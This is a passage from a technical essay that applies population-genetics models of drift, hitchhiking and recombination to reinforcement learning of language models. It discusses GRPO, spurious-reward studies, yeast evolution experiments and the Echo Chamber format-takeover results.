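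where ρ is the learning rate. Doerr and Zheng (2019), in *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift in Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, follow a neutral bit, one with no effect on a string's quality. Its probability has no expected change, and the variance of each step is ρ²q(1 - q)/μ. They prove that the bit becomes effectively fixed after a number of iterations on the order of μ/ρ². With ρ = 1, the algorithm forgets its old probabilities completely, and the neutral bit behaves exactly like a variant among μ chromosomes in the Wright-Fisher model.

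Halving ρ roughly doubles the time the algorithm needs to learn the useful bits, but it quadruples the time a neutral bit takes to become fixed. This is the TN result, derived differently. Doerr and Zheng also bound the chance that a neutral bit strays early, and this risk can be summed over many bits. For μ = 100 and ρ = 0.1, their bound implies a less than 1% chance that any of 1,000 neutral bits leaves the range from 0.25 to 0.75 within 25 iterations. A neutral bit typically takes on the order of 10,000 iterations to become fixed.

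These algorithms draw each bit independently, which amounts to unlimited recombination in every generation. A useless bit can't stay associated with a particular useful one for long, but finite sampling still eventually fixes every useless bit at one value. Recombination and averaging over many samples solve different problems, so a process can have plenty of one and too little of the other.

Drift does no harm when it fixes a truly useless bit at one value, but *General Univariate Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) explains that the same mathematics applies to a bit that is only temporarily neutral. In the LeadingOnes benchmark, a bit has no effect until all the bits before it are right, and by then drift may have fixed it at the wrong value. A language model could lose a habit of double-checking in the same way if it practiced for a long time on problems too easy for the habit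 to matter. Some of these algorithms succeed despite drift, even with very small samples, but drift can slow them drastically.

### Equally correct solutions

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, apply the Wright-Fisher model to language models. They treat each complete solution to a prompt as a type with probability pᵢ, and describe training with batches of size B by the equation

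dpᵢ = Fᵢ(p) dt + (1/√B) × (√pᵢ dWᵢ - pᵢ Σₖ √pₖ dWₖ)

The first term is the systematic push. The dW terms are independent random shocks, and the subtraction keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Together the shocks give pᵢ a variance of pᵢ(1 - pᵢ)/B per unit of time, which is the Wright-Fisher variance with B in place of the number of chromosomes.

In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's derivation for GRPO, the systematic part of the update changes the probabilities of two correct solutions by the same proportion, so only noise changes the ratio between them. They conclude that probability drifts until one solution, or a small set, has nearly all of it. If two correct solutions differ only in a useless phrase, chance should therefore eventually eliminate one of them. Rad and colleagues, by contrast, find that the most common correct solution gains on the others even without noise.

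The derivation in the paper's appendix has √(η/B) where the main text has 1/√B. One unit of time in the equation is 1/η updates, or B/η rollouts. The variance per unit of time is therefore η/B, which is one over the number of rollouts used, as the TN result requires. A reader who sees only the 1/√B in the main text could miss that the variance depends on η as well as the batch size.

The experiment is a small simulation with no language model. It has twelve possible solutions, of which four are wrong and eight are correct. The correct solutions fall into three strategies, containing three, three and two solutions. The policy is a list of twelve probabilities. It is updated for 5,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.15, in five runs with different random seeds. Fixation means that, averaged over 50 steps, a single solution has a probability of at least 0.75 and a single strategy at least 0.9.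 Under GRPO with B = 16, the median run reached fixation after about 4,700 steps. With B = 64, no run had reached it by step 5,000.

This result is in the direction the theory predicts, but it supports the theory only weakly. If the time to fixation is proportional to B, a batch of 64 should take around 18,800 steps, and the simulation stopped long before that. It is also unclear how batch size entered the main GRPO simulation, because its stated update rule rewards each correct solution equally and contains no quantity estimated from a batch. A parallel version, which samples groups of 8 to 32 and adjusts the log-probabilities, does contain noise from finite batches.

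More fundamentally, drift in GRPO may not end with one survivor, because a policy-gradient step acts on the log-odds, whereas the noise in the Wright-Fisher equation acts on the probabilities. Equal steps in log-odds change the probability q less as it nears 0 or 1. With a step size of 1 and half the rollouts succeeding, a group of eight drifts like a population of 512 chromosomes at q = 0.5 and like one of about 3,950 at q = 0.9. The probability of an inert habit therefore approaches 0 or 1 ever more slowly and never reaches them, though it can stay close to either for a very long time.

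Data from real models also fit the log-odds version better. Under the Wright-Fisher equation, drift lowers the policy's expected entropy from any starting point, but the walk in log-odds can raise it when the policy is already lopsided. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, its entropy rose during training without clipping and fell steadily with clipping.

Clipping is therefore another possible explanation when a model loses variety during training. The 2025 paper *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* examines the two limits separately. In three matched runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, removing the upper limit left average accuracy about the same but increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts. Some alternatives had evidently been lost because of the upper limit rather than chance.

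Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also describe a remedy. Adding an entropy reward of strength ε to the objective pulls the log-odds between two correct solutions back toward zero, so their variance settles at a level on the order of (η/B)/ε instead of growing forever. They acknowledge in their appendix that strict fixation occurs only when nothing keeps the probabilities above zero. A penalty for departing from the original model would also restrain drift, but it would pull the solutions' frequencies toward their original values instead of toward equality.

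To test this directly on a language model, researchers could train it many times at several batch sizes and count how often harmless phrases appear after training. If drift changes these frequencies, the phrases should become more common in some runs and less common in others, and the spread between runs should halve when the total number of rollouts quadruples. A bias would instead make the same phrases more common in most runs, and using more rollouts would not prevent this.

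### Random rewards and the size of the drift

Random rewards provide part of this test. Shao and colleagues tracked how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code reasoning, which at first sight is a good candidate for drift. Under spurious rewards, it rose from 65% of solutions to over 90%, a gain of about 1.6 in log-odds.

That is far more than the simple formula predicts for such a widespread habit. Suppose that over 300 updates of 2,048 rollouts, correct rewards would have raised a useful choice worth 20 points by 2 in log-odds. The spread of an inert habit over the same period would then be about 0.02. Noise passed on through shared parameters would widen that spread, but it would have to be dozens of times wider to explain the change in the code habit. Either the real noise is much larger than the formula allows, or something pushed the code habit in a consistent direction.

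Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping provides that push. Chen and colleagues reject this explanation, partly on the experimental grounds given earlier, and propose that wrongly assigned rewards harm strong models less. In a group of G rollouts of which c are correct, an accurate checker would give the correct ones a total advantage of c(1 - c/G), before any division by the standard deviation. Chen and colleagues define the damage as the amount by which the total under random rewards falls short of this, and show that it has a mean of c(G - c)/G and a variance of c(G - c)/(4G). Once more than half the rollouts are correct, both fall as the model improves, which fits their observation that accuracy fluctuates less in stronger models.

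This argument explains why random rewards damage a strong model less, but not why they would improve it. The average damage, c(G - c)/G, equals the ideal advantage, c(1 - c/G), so random rewards give the correct rollouts an average total advantage of 0. With 12 correct rollouts out of 16, for example, the damage and the ideal advantage are both 3.

Another of their results supports the account of drift more directly. Without clipping, the expected change in entropy from one update is proportional to η²/G for all but the smallest groups. Over T updates with ηT held fixed, the total is proportional to 1/(TG), so the effect of noise again depends on the total number of rollouts. When they replaced their usual training problems with harder ones from past AIME competitions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over twenty passes resembled a random walk, with little real improvement. Two stronger models,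 QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, did improve early on in the same setting.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains on MATH-500 to contaminated data. If the model has seen a problem before, the correct answer already has a high probability, and only the required answer format is unlikely. Once training makes the format more common, the model gives the memorized answer in that format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, a small change in one habit, the format, could produce a large jump in accuracy, and the jump would be a poor measure of how much the model's habits had changed overall.

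The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, evaluated the untrained models poorly, and that training should at least beat what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without it. The version of the *Spurious Rewards* abstract they quote lists a gain of 16.4 points from rewarding the answer format alone, about three-quarters of the gain from random rewards. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that random rewards brought no consistent improvement and sometimes did harm.

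Mao and colleagues come closest to the repeated runs that a test of drift needs, although they measured accuracy, not incidental habits. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its general training and one from shortly afterwards, when it had begun training on more selected, task-focused text. The earlier version solved 2.5% of their synthetic arithmetic problems and the later one 13.5%. Each version generated rollouts, the rollouts received random rewards, and both versions then trained on the same rollouts and rewards. They did 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination of the version that generated the rollouts and the version trained on them.

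| Rollouts from | Version trained | Average gain (percentage points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Earlier version** | Earlier | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| **Earlier version** | Later | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| **Later version** | Earlier | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| **Later version** | Later | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Since the problems were synthetic, memorized answers can't account for the jump to 80%. But that run gained 66.5 points, out of a total of about 72 for all sixteen runs, so the other fifteen gained only about 0.4 on average. The standard error of the sixteen-run average is at least 4.1 points, so the average gain of 4.5 is hardly distinguishable from zero. In the last row, a single lucky run can't explain the average gain of 13.7, because no run gained more than 43.5 points and at least six of the sixteen must have improved.

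Within each pair of rows, the chance associations between rewards and text were identical, yet the later version's accuracy still changed much more. Drift in habits visibly changes accuracy only if those habits can switch some ability on or off, and the earlier version apparently had little such ability. The rollouts also stayed fixed throughout training. If updates reused the same rollouts, they repeated the same chance associations instead of averaging over new ones, which would make the spread between runs much larger than it would be with 500 fresh batches.

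In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens, starting from a version of the model with 20.5% accuracy and using 32 runs per condition. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning, the best run finished at 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The rewards were equally uninformative in both conditions, so the difference must come from which choices the model was making under each prompt, since those were the choices that chance could change. With the math instruction, the model was presumably making the same choices about format and working that the test later required, so random changes to them could affect its accuracy. With a fully random prompt, it was making other choices, and changes to those had little effect on its arithmetic.

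## Habits tied to a successful strategy

Chance associations between a habit and success differ from batch to batch, so they average out as rollouts accumulate. But if the policy itself links two habits, such as usually adding a certain phrase when it uses a certain method, they appear together in every batch. Training that makes the method more common then makes the phrase more common too, even though training does not, on average, directly reinforce a phrase that has no effect on success. Population geneticists worked out the corresponding effect for genes in the 1970s.

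### A neutral variant beside a favored one

Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, named the effect and calculated how much it can raise the frequency of a neutral variant. In their simplest model, each organism has a single copy of each chromosome. A helpful mutation arises on one chromosome, and its carriers leave 1 + g offspring for every one that other organisms leave. A nearby gene has two neutral versions, and the "passenger" is the version on the chromosome where the mutation arose.

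Let p be the frequency of the mutation, u the passenger's share among chromosomes with the mutation, and v its share among chromosomes without it. The passenger's overall frequency is then pu + (1 - p)v. At the start u is 1, because the only chromosome with the mutation also has the passenger. Selection raises p, but it doesn't change u or v, since carriers of the mutation do equally well with or without the passenger. Only recombination changes u and v, and it shrinks the gap between them by the same factor in every generation:

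next (u - v) = (1 - r)(u - v)

This is closely related to the decay of linkage disequilibrium, because D equals p(1 - p)(u - v). Without selection, p stays constant, so D shrinks at the same rate as the gap u - v.

With r = 0, the gap never shrinks. Every carrier of the mutation descends from the first one and inherits its passenger, so when the mutation reaches fixation, the passenger does too. *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection* (2021) notes that in organisms without recombination, such as bacteria, a helpful mutation may eliminate the variation on an entire chromosome in this way.

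If there is some recombination, a few copies of the mutation move onto chromosomes with the other neutral version, which then spreads as well. For a passenger that starts at frequency x and a mutation that starts at frequency p₀, the passenger's final frequency is about

1 - (1 - x) × (r/g) × ln(1/p₀)

The mutation takes roughly ln(1/p₀)/g generations to become common. Multiplying this number by r gives the chance that a line of descent recombined in that time, and 1 - x is the chance that a line that recombined picked up the other version.

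The approximation works when recombination is weak compared with selection. Maynard Smith and Haigh also calculated the following exact values for a mutation that starts at a frequency of one in a million and a passenger that starts at 50%.

| Advantage (g) | Recombination rate (r) | r/g | Passenger's final frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 94% |
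| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 74% |

The size of this effect depends mainly on r relative to g. A mutation with a tenth of the advantage raises the passenger's frequency almost as much if recombination is also ten times rarer. For genes on different chromosomes, where r is one half, the passenger would stay very close to 50%.

Barton (1998) points out in *The effect of hitch-hiking on neutral genealogies* that this first analysis treated the spread of the passenger as deterministic. Most new mutations, even helpful ones, die out by chance. Those that survive have usually spread faster in their first generations than the model assumes, which leaves less time for recombination. Maynard Smith and Haigh therefore expected their formula to understate hitchhiking only slightly.

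As the theory predicts, fruit flies have little genetic variation near the centromeres and ends of their chromosomes, where recombination is rare, and variation increases with the recombination rate across much of the genome. Low mutation rates in those regions probably don't explain this pattern, because they would also reduce the differences between species, and the differences from a sibling species hardly depend on recombination.

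### Yeast with and without sex

*Sex speeds adaptation by altering the dynamics of molecular evolution* (McDonald, Rice and Desai, 2016) describes a direct test of recombination in which baker's yeast evolved with and without sex. Yeast cells can multiply as clones or mate and shuffle their chromosomes. Each population started from a single clone. Twelve stayed asexual, and six mated every 90 generations. The effective population size was about 100,000. Over about 1,000 generations, with 11 rounds of mating, the sexual populations adapted significantly faster. The researchers found no sign in separate checks that differences in mutation rate or in adaptation to the mating procedure explained this.

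Earlier experiments, such as *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations* (Gray and Goddard, 2012), had also compared yeast with and without sex, but hardly any had followed changes in the DNA. McDonald and colleagues sequenced four sexual and four asexual populations every 90 generations and tracked individual mutations. They counted a mutation as fixed if its frequency was above 80% at the last sequencing.

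| Type of mutation | Asexual: observed | Asexual: fixed | Sexual: observed | Sexual: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a protein | 111 | 88 (79%) | 98 | 22 (22%) |
| Synonymous (leaves the protein unchanged) | 27 | 20 (74%) | 22 | 0 |
| Lies between genes | 45 | 35 (78%) | 47 | 5 (11%) |
| **Total** | 183 | 143 (78%) | 167 | 27 (16%) |

(A version of the original table has 58 in place of 98, but its total and percentage are only consistent with 98.)

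Synonymous mutations usually have little or no effect on the cell, yet in the asexual populations they became fixed about as often as mutations that changed a protein. A mutation's own effect therefore had little to do with whether it spread. Groups of unrelated mutations rose and fell together because they were in the same clones, so the 27 synonymous mutations are not independent evidence. The contrast with 0 out of 22 in the sexual populations is still striking. The percentages apply only to mutations that had reached a frequency of about 10%, since the sequencing could not reliably detect rarer ones.

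To find out which mutations were harmful, McDonald and colleagues crossed evolved yeast with its ancestor. This put each mutation into many genetic backgrounds, so its average success over the next 70 generations reflected its own effect. Some mutations that had become fixed in asexual populations were significantly harmful. Every group of mutations that became fixed contained at least one helpful mutation, which could have carried the harmful ones along.

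The researchers found no harmful mutation that had become fixed in a sexual population. A mutation in the gene MET2 that had spread in a sexual population was harmful in the ancestor, but tests showed it was helpful in the evolved yeast, because other mutations had changed its effect. Other mutations may have similar interactions that the experiment did not detect.

Perhaps surprisingly, mating once in 90 generations was enough, even though the recombination rate for genes on different chromosomes averaged only about 0.006 per generation. That is close to the rate in the last row of the earlier table, at which a new neutral mutation, starting near 0% instead of 50%, would stop spreading at around half the population. This roughly matches the sexual yeast, where some mutations briefly hitchhiked to moderate frequencies and then either stayed there or disappeared.

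### A policy with two choices

A simple policy can reproduce hitchhiking without any chromosomes. Suppose a model solves a problem with strategy A, which it picks with probability p = 0.2, or with strategy B. It then ends its answer with a cheerful remark, with probability 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B. A succeeds 60% of the time and B succeeds 40% of the time, with or without the remark. A typical 100 rollouts look like this:

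| | With the remark | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategy A** | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| **Strategy B** | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| **Total** | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The remark appears in 42% of rollouts. If it were independent of the strategy, it would appear together with A in 0.2 × 0.42 = 0.084 of them. They actually appear together in 0.18, so D = 0.096. Rollouts with the remark succeed about 49% of the time and rollouts without it about 41%, so someone comparing them could easily conclude that the remark helps.

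Training can adjust three probabilities: those of A, the remark after A, and the remark after B. A succeeds 20 percentage points more often than B, so the expected gradient on A's log-odds is p(1 - p) × 0.2 = 0.032.

The remark makes no difference to success after either strategy, so on average its probability stays at 0.9 after A and 0.3 after the other strategy. Its overall frequency still rises, because it equals 0.3 + 0.6p and p is rising. The table shows the expected course of training, with progress measured as before by ηT, the step size times the number of updates.

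| ηT | Rollouts that use A | Rollouts with the remark | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% | 0.096 |
| 33 | 50% | 60% | 0.150 |
| 65 | 80% | 78% | 0.096 |
| 99 | 90% | 84% | 0.054 |
| 574 | 99% | 89% | 0.006 |

As the model shifts toward using only A, the share of rollouts containing the remark approaches 90%. For a small step, this share changes by D times the change in the log-odds of A, so D measures how strongly a shift toward A affects the habit. By the end, D is close to zero, but only because the model rarely uses B. The remark still appears with probability 0.9 under A and 0.3 under B, so the habit is as closely tied to A as before.

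In Maynard Smith and Haigh's notation, u is 0.9, v is 0.3, and r is 0, because nothing in this model shrinks the gap of 0.6. In a comparable sexual population, the starting frequencies are the same, the two genes are on different chromosomes, and the favored variant has an advantage of 0.1. Selection raises the passenger by about 0.1 × 0.096, or one percentage point, in the first generation. D then falls by nearly half in each generation, so the total gain is about two points, from 42% to 44%. Without recombination, the passenger would reach 90%, as it does in the policy.

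Passengers can spread even when the favored variant does not start as a new mutation on a single chromosome. *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus*, a study of monkeyflowers at a copper mine, includes simulations in which the favored variant started at a frequency of 5% or 10%. Passengers within a recombination rate of about 0.005 of that variant still reached high frequencies under a wide range of conditions.

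The order of the two choices matters, because an inert habit can hitchhike only on a choice the model has already made in the text. Suppose the model instead opens with the remark in 42% of rollouts, then uses A about 43% of the time after the remark and 3% of the time without it. The counts for 100 rollouts would be the same as before, but the remark would no longer be inert, because it would make the better strategy more likely. It would therefore get an expected push of about 0.019.

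A harmful habit can spread like an inert one. Suppose the remark again comes after the strategy but lowers the success rate by two percentage points, perhaps because it sometimes interferes with the checker. The update now makes the remark less likely after strategy A, but only weakly. Strategy A still reaches 90% of rollouts at an ηT of roughly 100, and the remark rises with it. Lowering the remark from 90% to 50% of rollouts would then take a further ηT of more than 600. Unlike the asexual yeast, the policy can lose the harmful remark without a new mutation, because some of its rollouts use A without the remark.

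### More rollouts do not help

In this model, a larger batch doesn't reduce hitchhiking. With eight rollouts, the D between the remark and the strategy in the sample is about 0.096, with a standard deviation of 0.07. With 512 rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.009. The extra rollouts bring the estimate closer to the policy's true value of 0.096, not to zero. They make both the updates to the strategy and the habit's tendency to follow it more reliable.

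Maynard Smith and Haigh found something similar when they compared hitchhiking with drift. They estimated how long each process would take to eliminate half of all neutral variation. They assumed that helpful mutations with an advantage of 0.1 occurred repeatedly and that the fittest organisms left 1.25 times the average number of offspring.

| Population size | Half-life under drift (generations) | Half-life under hitchhiking (generations) |
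|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10,000 | 22,900 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 49,100 |

A hundredfold increase in population size slows drift a hundredfold but only about halves the speed of hitchhiking. Critics still argued that hitchhiking was generally unimportant. In a 1976 reply, *The hitch-hiking effect*, Maynard Smith and Haigh acknowledged that they would be wrong if the figure of 1.25 were typically much lower. That dispute was about how often helpful mutations spread in nature, and it doesn't affect the calculation for a single mutation.

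Hitchhiking can also happen without genes. *Cultural linkage* (2019) simulates people who copy a useful trait according to how much it benefits its users. A neutral trait that happened to accompany the useful one often became common too. Chance and the invention of new variants later made the neutral trait rarer. The two-choice policy has no equivalent of invention, so the remark stays near 90% unless something else in training weakens its association with A.

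### One format takes over

To test whether real language models behave like this, researchers need to know which habits and strategies a model had before reinforcement learning. Developers rarely publish their training data, so for *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues trained their own models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. Nearly all the models learned from the same general mathematical text, plus various mixtures of three sets of worked problems, each with a recognizable format.

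| Dataset | Worked problems | Format of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| **TinyGSM** | 12.3 million | A Python function, always with the same name, that begins by repeating the question |
| **OpenMathInstruct1** | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags |
| **OpenMathInstruct2** | 14 million | Ordinary language, with the final answer in a box |

Zhao and colleagues then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They mostly used PPO. Throughout training they recorded which format each solution followed.

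A small model that had learned from all three datasets was writing nearly all of its solutions in the TinyGSM format before it finished its first pass through the training problems. Its accuracy also rose fastest during this period. But near the end of training, the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly, so the model had probably lost some useful alternatives along with the other formats.

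The format that came to dominate was not always the most common one at the start. One small model had been trained on TinyGSM and on four passes through OpenMathInstruct1. At first it used the OpenMathInstruct1 format for 62% of its solutions and the TinyGSM format for 28%, but it soon switched almost entirely to TinyGSM. This switch fits the two-choice model well, provided that TinyGSM was the better strategy, but it does not fit the idea that training simply amplifies whatever is most common.

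The training method also mattered. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, PPO left some solutions in ordinary language and reached about the same accuracy. Expert iteration, which collects correct solutions and retrains the original model on them each round, shifted the formats only a little. With GRPO, one format took over, as with PPO, but accuracy often collapsed temporarily during training.

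### Winners that were less accurate

Most of the small models settled on the format that had been most accurate at the start, but not all did. When Zhao and colleagues increased the OpenMathInstruct1 data from four passes to eight, the initial mix of formats stayed about the same and TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate. But the model switched to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its overall accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues call this a failure mode of reinforcement learning.

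The larger models also ended up using different formats. With all three datasets, the 1-billion-parameter model ended up writing in ordinary language, although that had been its rarest format and TinyGSM had been more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model can better solve problems in ordinary language, while a small one relies on simple code. This may explain the larger model's final format, but not why the first updates favored a format that was less accurate at the time.

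Part of the answer may be that the accuracy of a format across all problems can be misleading. The update depends on which format works better on the same problem, and a model may use different formats for different problems. Consider a made-up example with equal numbers of easy and hard problems:

| | Share of solutions in TinyGSM format | Success with TinyGSM | Success with the other format |
|---|---|---|---|
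| **Easy problems** | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| **Hard problems** | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Overall, 63% of the TinyGSM solutions are correct, compared with 26% of the others. But the other format is five points better on both kinds of problem, so the expected update favors it every time. Zhao and colleagues do not report accuracy in a way that would show whether this happened in their models.

This explanation could account for the larger models' gains in accuracy, but not easily for the small model's decline. If the update favors the better format on each problem, accuracy should rise. More generally, a small enough step along the exact gradient can't lower the average reward on the training problems. So the decline must involve something outside the two-choice model, such as steps that were too large, errors in PPO's predicted rewards, or differences between the training and test problems. Chance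 is a less likely cause, because GRPO favored the same formats as PPO after both four and eight passes, and accuracy with GRPO also collapsed after eight.

### What traveled with the format

In these experiments, the format itself affected the success rate, because a computer does the arithmetic when a solution is written in code, while a model that writes in ordinary language has to do the arithmetic itself. In terms of the two-choice model, the format is closer to the strategy than to the remark.

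*Echo Chamber* is therefore good evidence that one strategy can quickly take over. To show hitchhiking, we would also need to follow an inert detail that comes with the format. The name of the TinyGSM function probably wasn't inert, even though a function returns the same result whatever its name is. The researchers' program looked for that exact name to find the code to run, so a correct solution with a different name would probably have counted as wrong.

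The repeated question at the start of the function is a better candidate. It sits in a docstring, which is explanatory text that doesn't affect what the code calculates. When TinyGSM replaced a format without docstrings, the docstrings must have spread with it, whether or not they helped. They may well have helped, though, because a model that has just copied the question might make fewer mistakes in the code that follows.

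Zhao and colleagues also trained one model on TinyGSM alone, without even the general mathematical text, so it had no other format to abandon. At first its docstrings used a mixture of single and double quotation marks, which Python treats alike, but during reinforcement learning it settled on one style. This can't be hitchhiking of the kind in the two-choice model, because the quotation marks come right after an opening line that practically all the solutions share, so there was no earlier choice of strategy to carry them along.

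Drift could have changed the model's style of quotation mark, but a run with GRPO showed almost the same trends, which makes drift less likely. The style may instead have influenced the code that the model wrote next, or it may have changed because it shared parameters with more useful choices. Researchers could test whether the style influences the code by forcing the original model to begin with each style on the same problems and comparing its accuracy.

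Researchers could test hitchhiking the same way, by adding a harmless closing remark to 90% of the TinyGSM solutions and 30% of the others before training a model from scratch. If the two-choice model is right, reinforcement learning that favors TinyGSM should raise the remark's overall frequency to nearly 90%, while its frequency within each format stays about the same. If the remark instead became less common within the TinyGSM solutions, something in training would be separating it from the strategy.

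## Which step of training does the work of recombination

In the two-choice model, the remark spread with strategy A because nothing weakened the association between them. New combinations come from sampling rollouts, although the optimistic argument is that averaging would weaken such associations between habits, as recombination does between genes. Sampling is the first of four steps in a round of training, followed by scoring the rollouts, averaging their gradients and updating the parameters.

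### One round of training

Suppose only two of the eight rollouts in a group from the two-choice model use strategy A, and both end with the remark. The group then contains no example of A without the remark.

Scoring gives each finished rollout a number without changing its text. Averaging combines the eight gradients into one set of parameter changes, which depends on how the strategy and the remark correlated with success in that group. Neither averaging nor the update that follows produces text, so the missing combination can appear only when the policy samples again. The policy picks A with probability 0.2 and then omits the remark with probability 0.1, so about 2 in 100 new rollouts will use A without the remark, even if no earlier rollout did.

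An asexual population can't separate a helpful gene from a passenger gene without a new mutation, because offspring inherit both. Rollouts have no descendants. The training program discards them after use and samples the next batch from the policy's probabilities.

Averaging also happens in populations without recombination, so it can't be what recombination adds. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) models asexual organisms whose genomes are lists of continuous numbers, like the parameters of a network. Each offspring inherits its parent's list with small random mutations, and selection shifts the population's average toward higher fitness. Grimmer argues that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from random samples of data, becomes a faithful simulation of such a population once it includes the right noise for genetic drift. (An individual here is a complete set of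 parameters, whereas in the rest of this section it is a rollout.)

### New combinations at the same rate

Recombination and resampling both create combinations that the last generation lacked, but resampling does so at a fixed rate. The policy always draws the remark with probability 0.9 after strategy A and 0.3 after strategy B.

The table shows how many rollouts or chromosomes in 100 have both A and the remark if there is no training or selection. In both columns, A stays at 20% and the remark at 42%, so if the two were independent, 8.4 in 100 would have both.

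| Batch or generation | Rollouts from the policy | Genes on different chromosomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 18 | 13.2 |
| 2 | 18 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 18 | 9.6 |

Sampling at a higher temperature, which evens out the model's probabilities, would make the rare combinations more common. At a temperature of 2, a yes-or-no choice with odds of 9 to 1 gets odds of 3 to 1, so the remark's probability after A falls from 0.9 to 0.75. After B it rises from 0.3 to about 0.40. The gap shrinks from 0.6 to about 0.35, but it doesn't shrink further in the next batch, because sampling doesn't change the probabilities stored in the model.

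A training program could recombine rollouts in the biological sense by cutting each one after the strategy, swapping the endings of a fraction r of them at random, and training the model to imitate the results. The gap between 0.9 and 0.3 would then shrink by a factor of 1 - r each round, as it does for genes. This would work for a closing remark, but it would turn most other text into nonsense because the second half of a solution refers to the first.

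### Whole rollouts as clones

The way a policy represents its behavior determines how closely a habit stays tied to a successful solution. In the simplest representation, each whole rollout is a single option, like a clone. Suppose a prompt has only three possible rollouts: a correct solution with the habit, the same solution without it, and a wrong answer. The policy stores a log-weight for each rollout and samples it with probability proportional to the exponential of that log-weight.

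| | Probability | Advantage | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, with the habit** | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| **Correct, without it** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Wrong** | 0.5 | -0.5 | -0.25 |

The expected update to each rollout's log-weight is the rollout's probability times its advantage. After one step of size 1, the habit's odds among correct rollouts rise from 4 to 4 × e^0.15, or about 4.65. The odds rise even though the habit did not contribute to success, because the policy sampled the correct version with the habit four times as often as the one without it, so its expected update was four times as large.

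The lead grows as training continues. With small steps, the habit's share of correct rollouts increases from 80% to about 91% as accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, and to about 97% when accuracy reaches 99%.

This is the winner-take-all result of Rad and colleagues. If yᵢ is the share of correct rollouts that belong to mode i, their equations give

growth rate of yᵢ ∝ yᵢ - Σₖ yₖ²

A mode gains only while its share exceeds the sum of the squared shares. In the example that sum is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so the version at 0.8 gains and the version at 0.2 loses. With three correct modes at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the sum is 0.345. The second mode gains slightly at first, then loses once the largest mode's growth raises the sum above the second mode's share. Among wrong answers the sign is reversed, so the most common one falls fastest and the remaining errors become more evenly spread.

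Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same effect. In their formula, the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct solutions' probabilities is proportional to the difference between those probabilities. Averaged over the group, the change is 0.5 × (0.4 - 0.1) = 0.15, as in the example. They tested this on a small artificial policy with a fixed list of outputs, three of them correct. The policy concentrated on the correct output that was most probable at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, chance gave one correct output an early lead, and the updates then amplified that lead.

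The losing solutions also become hard to recover. A solution with a probability of 0.01 is missing from about 92% of groups of eight rollouts, and it receives no credit from those groups.

These simulations confirm the mathematics for a policy that satisfies its assumptions, but they don't show that a language model does. Rad and colleagues ran experiments on a real model, but they studied unreliable rewards, not competition between correct solutions. Lochab and colleagues trained language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters using a modified GRPO that gives more credit to underrepresented correct responses. This raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved at least once in 64 attempts by up to 10 percentage points. The improvement is good evidence that ordinary GRPO loses useful alternatives, but drift or clipping could also cause the loss. The modified method isn't recombination either,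 because it makes rare solutions more common without combining parts of different solutions.

### Why two analyses disagree

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar also treat whole solutions as competing types, but they use a different update geometry (the rule for turning advantages into changes in probability). In their analysis, only noise can change the ratio between two correct solutions.

The winner-take-all result comes from an ordinary gradient step on the log-weights, where the push on each log-weight is its probability times its advantage. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar instead use a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities. This cancels the factor of probability, so the push is the advantage alone. In the example, both correct versions get a push of 0.5, so the odds between them stay at 4.

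Rad and colleagues derive both rules, the second by including in each step a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The more familiar penalty, for moving away from the original model, would not by itself make the competition neutral.

Even within the same geometry, the result depends on the algorithm. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that STaR, an older method that retrains a model on its own correct solutions, does produce a single winner. But this result also depends on how the analysis represents the update, because a model that learned to reproduce those correct solutions exactly would keep the odds at 4.

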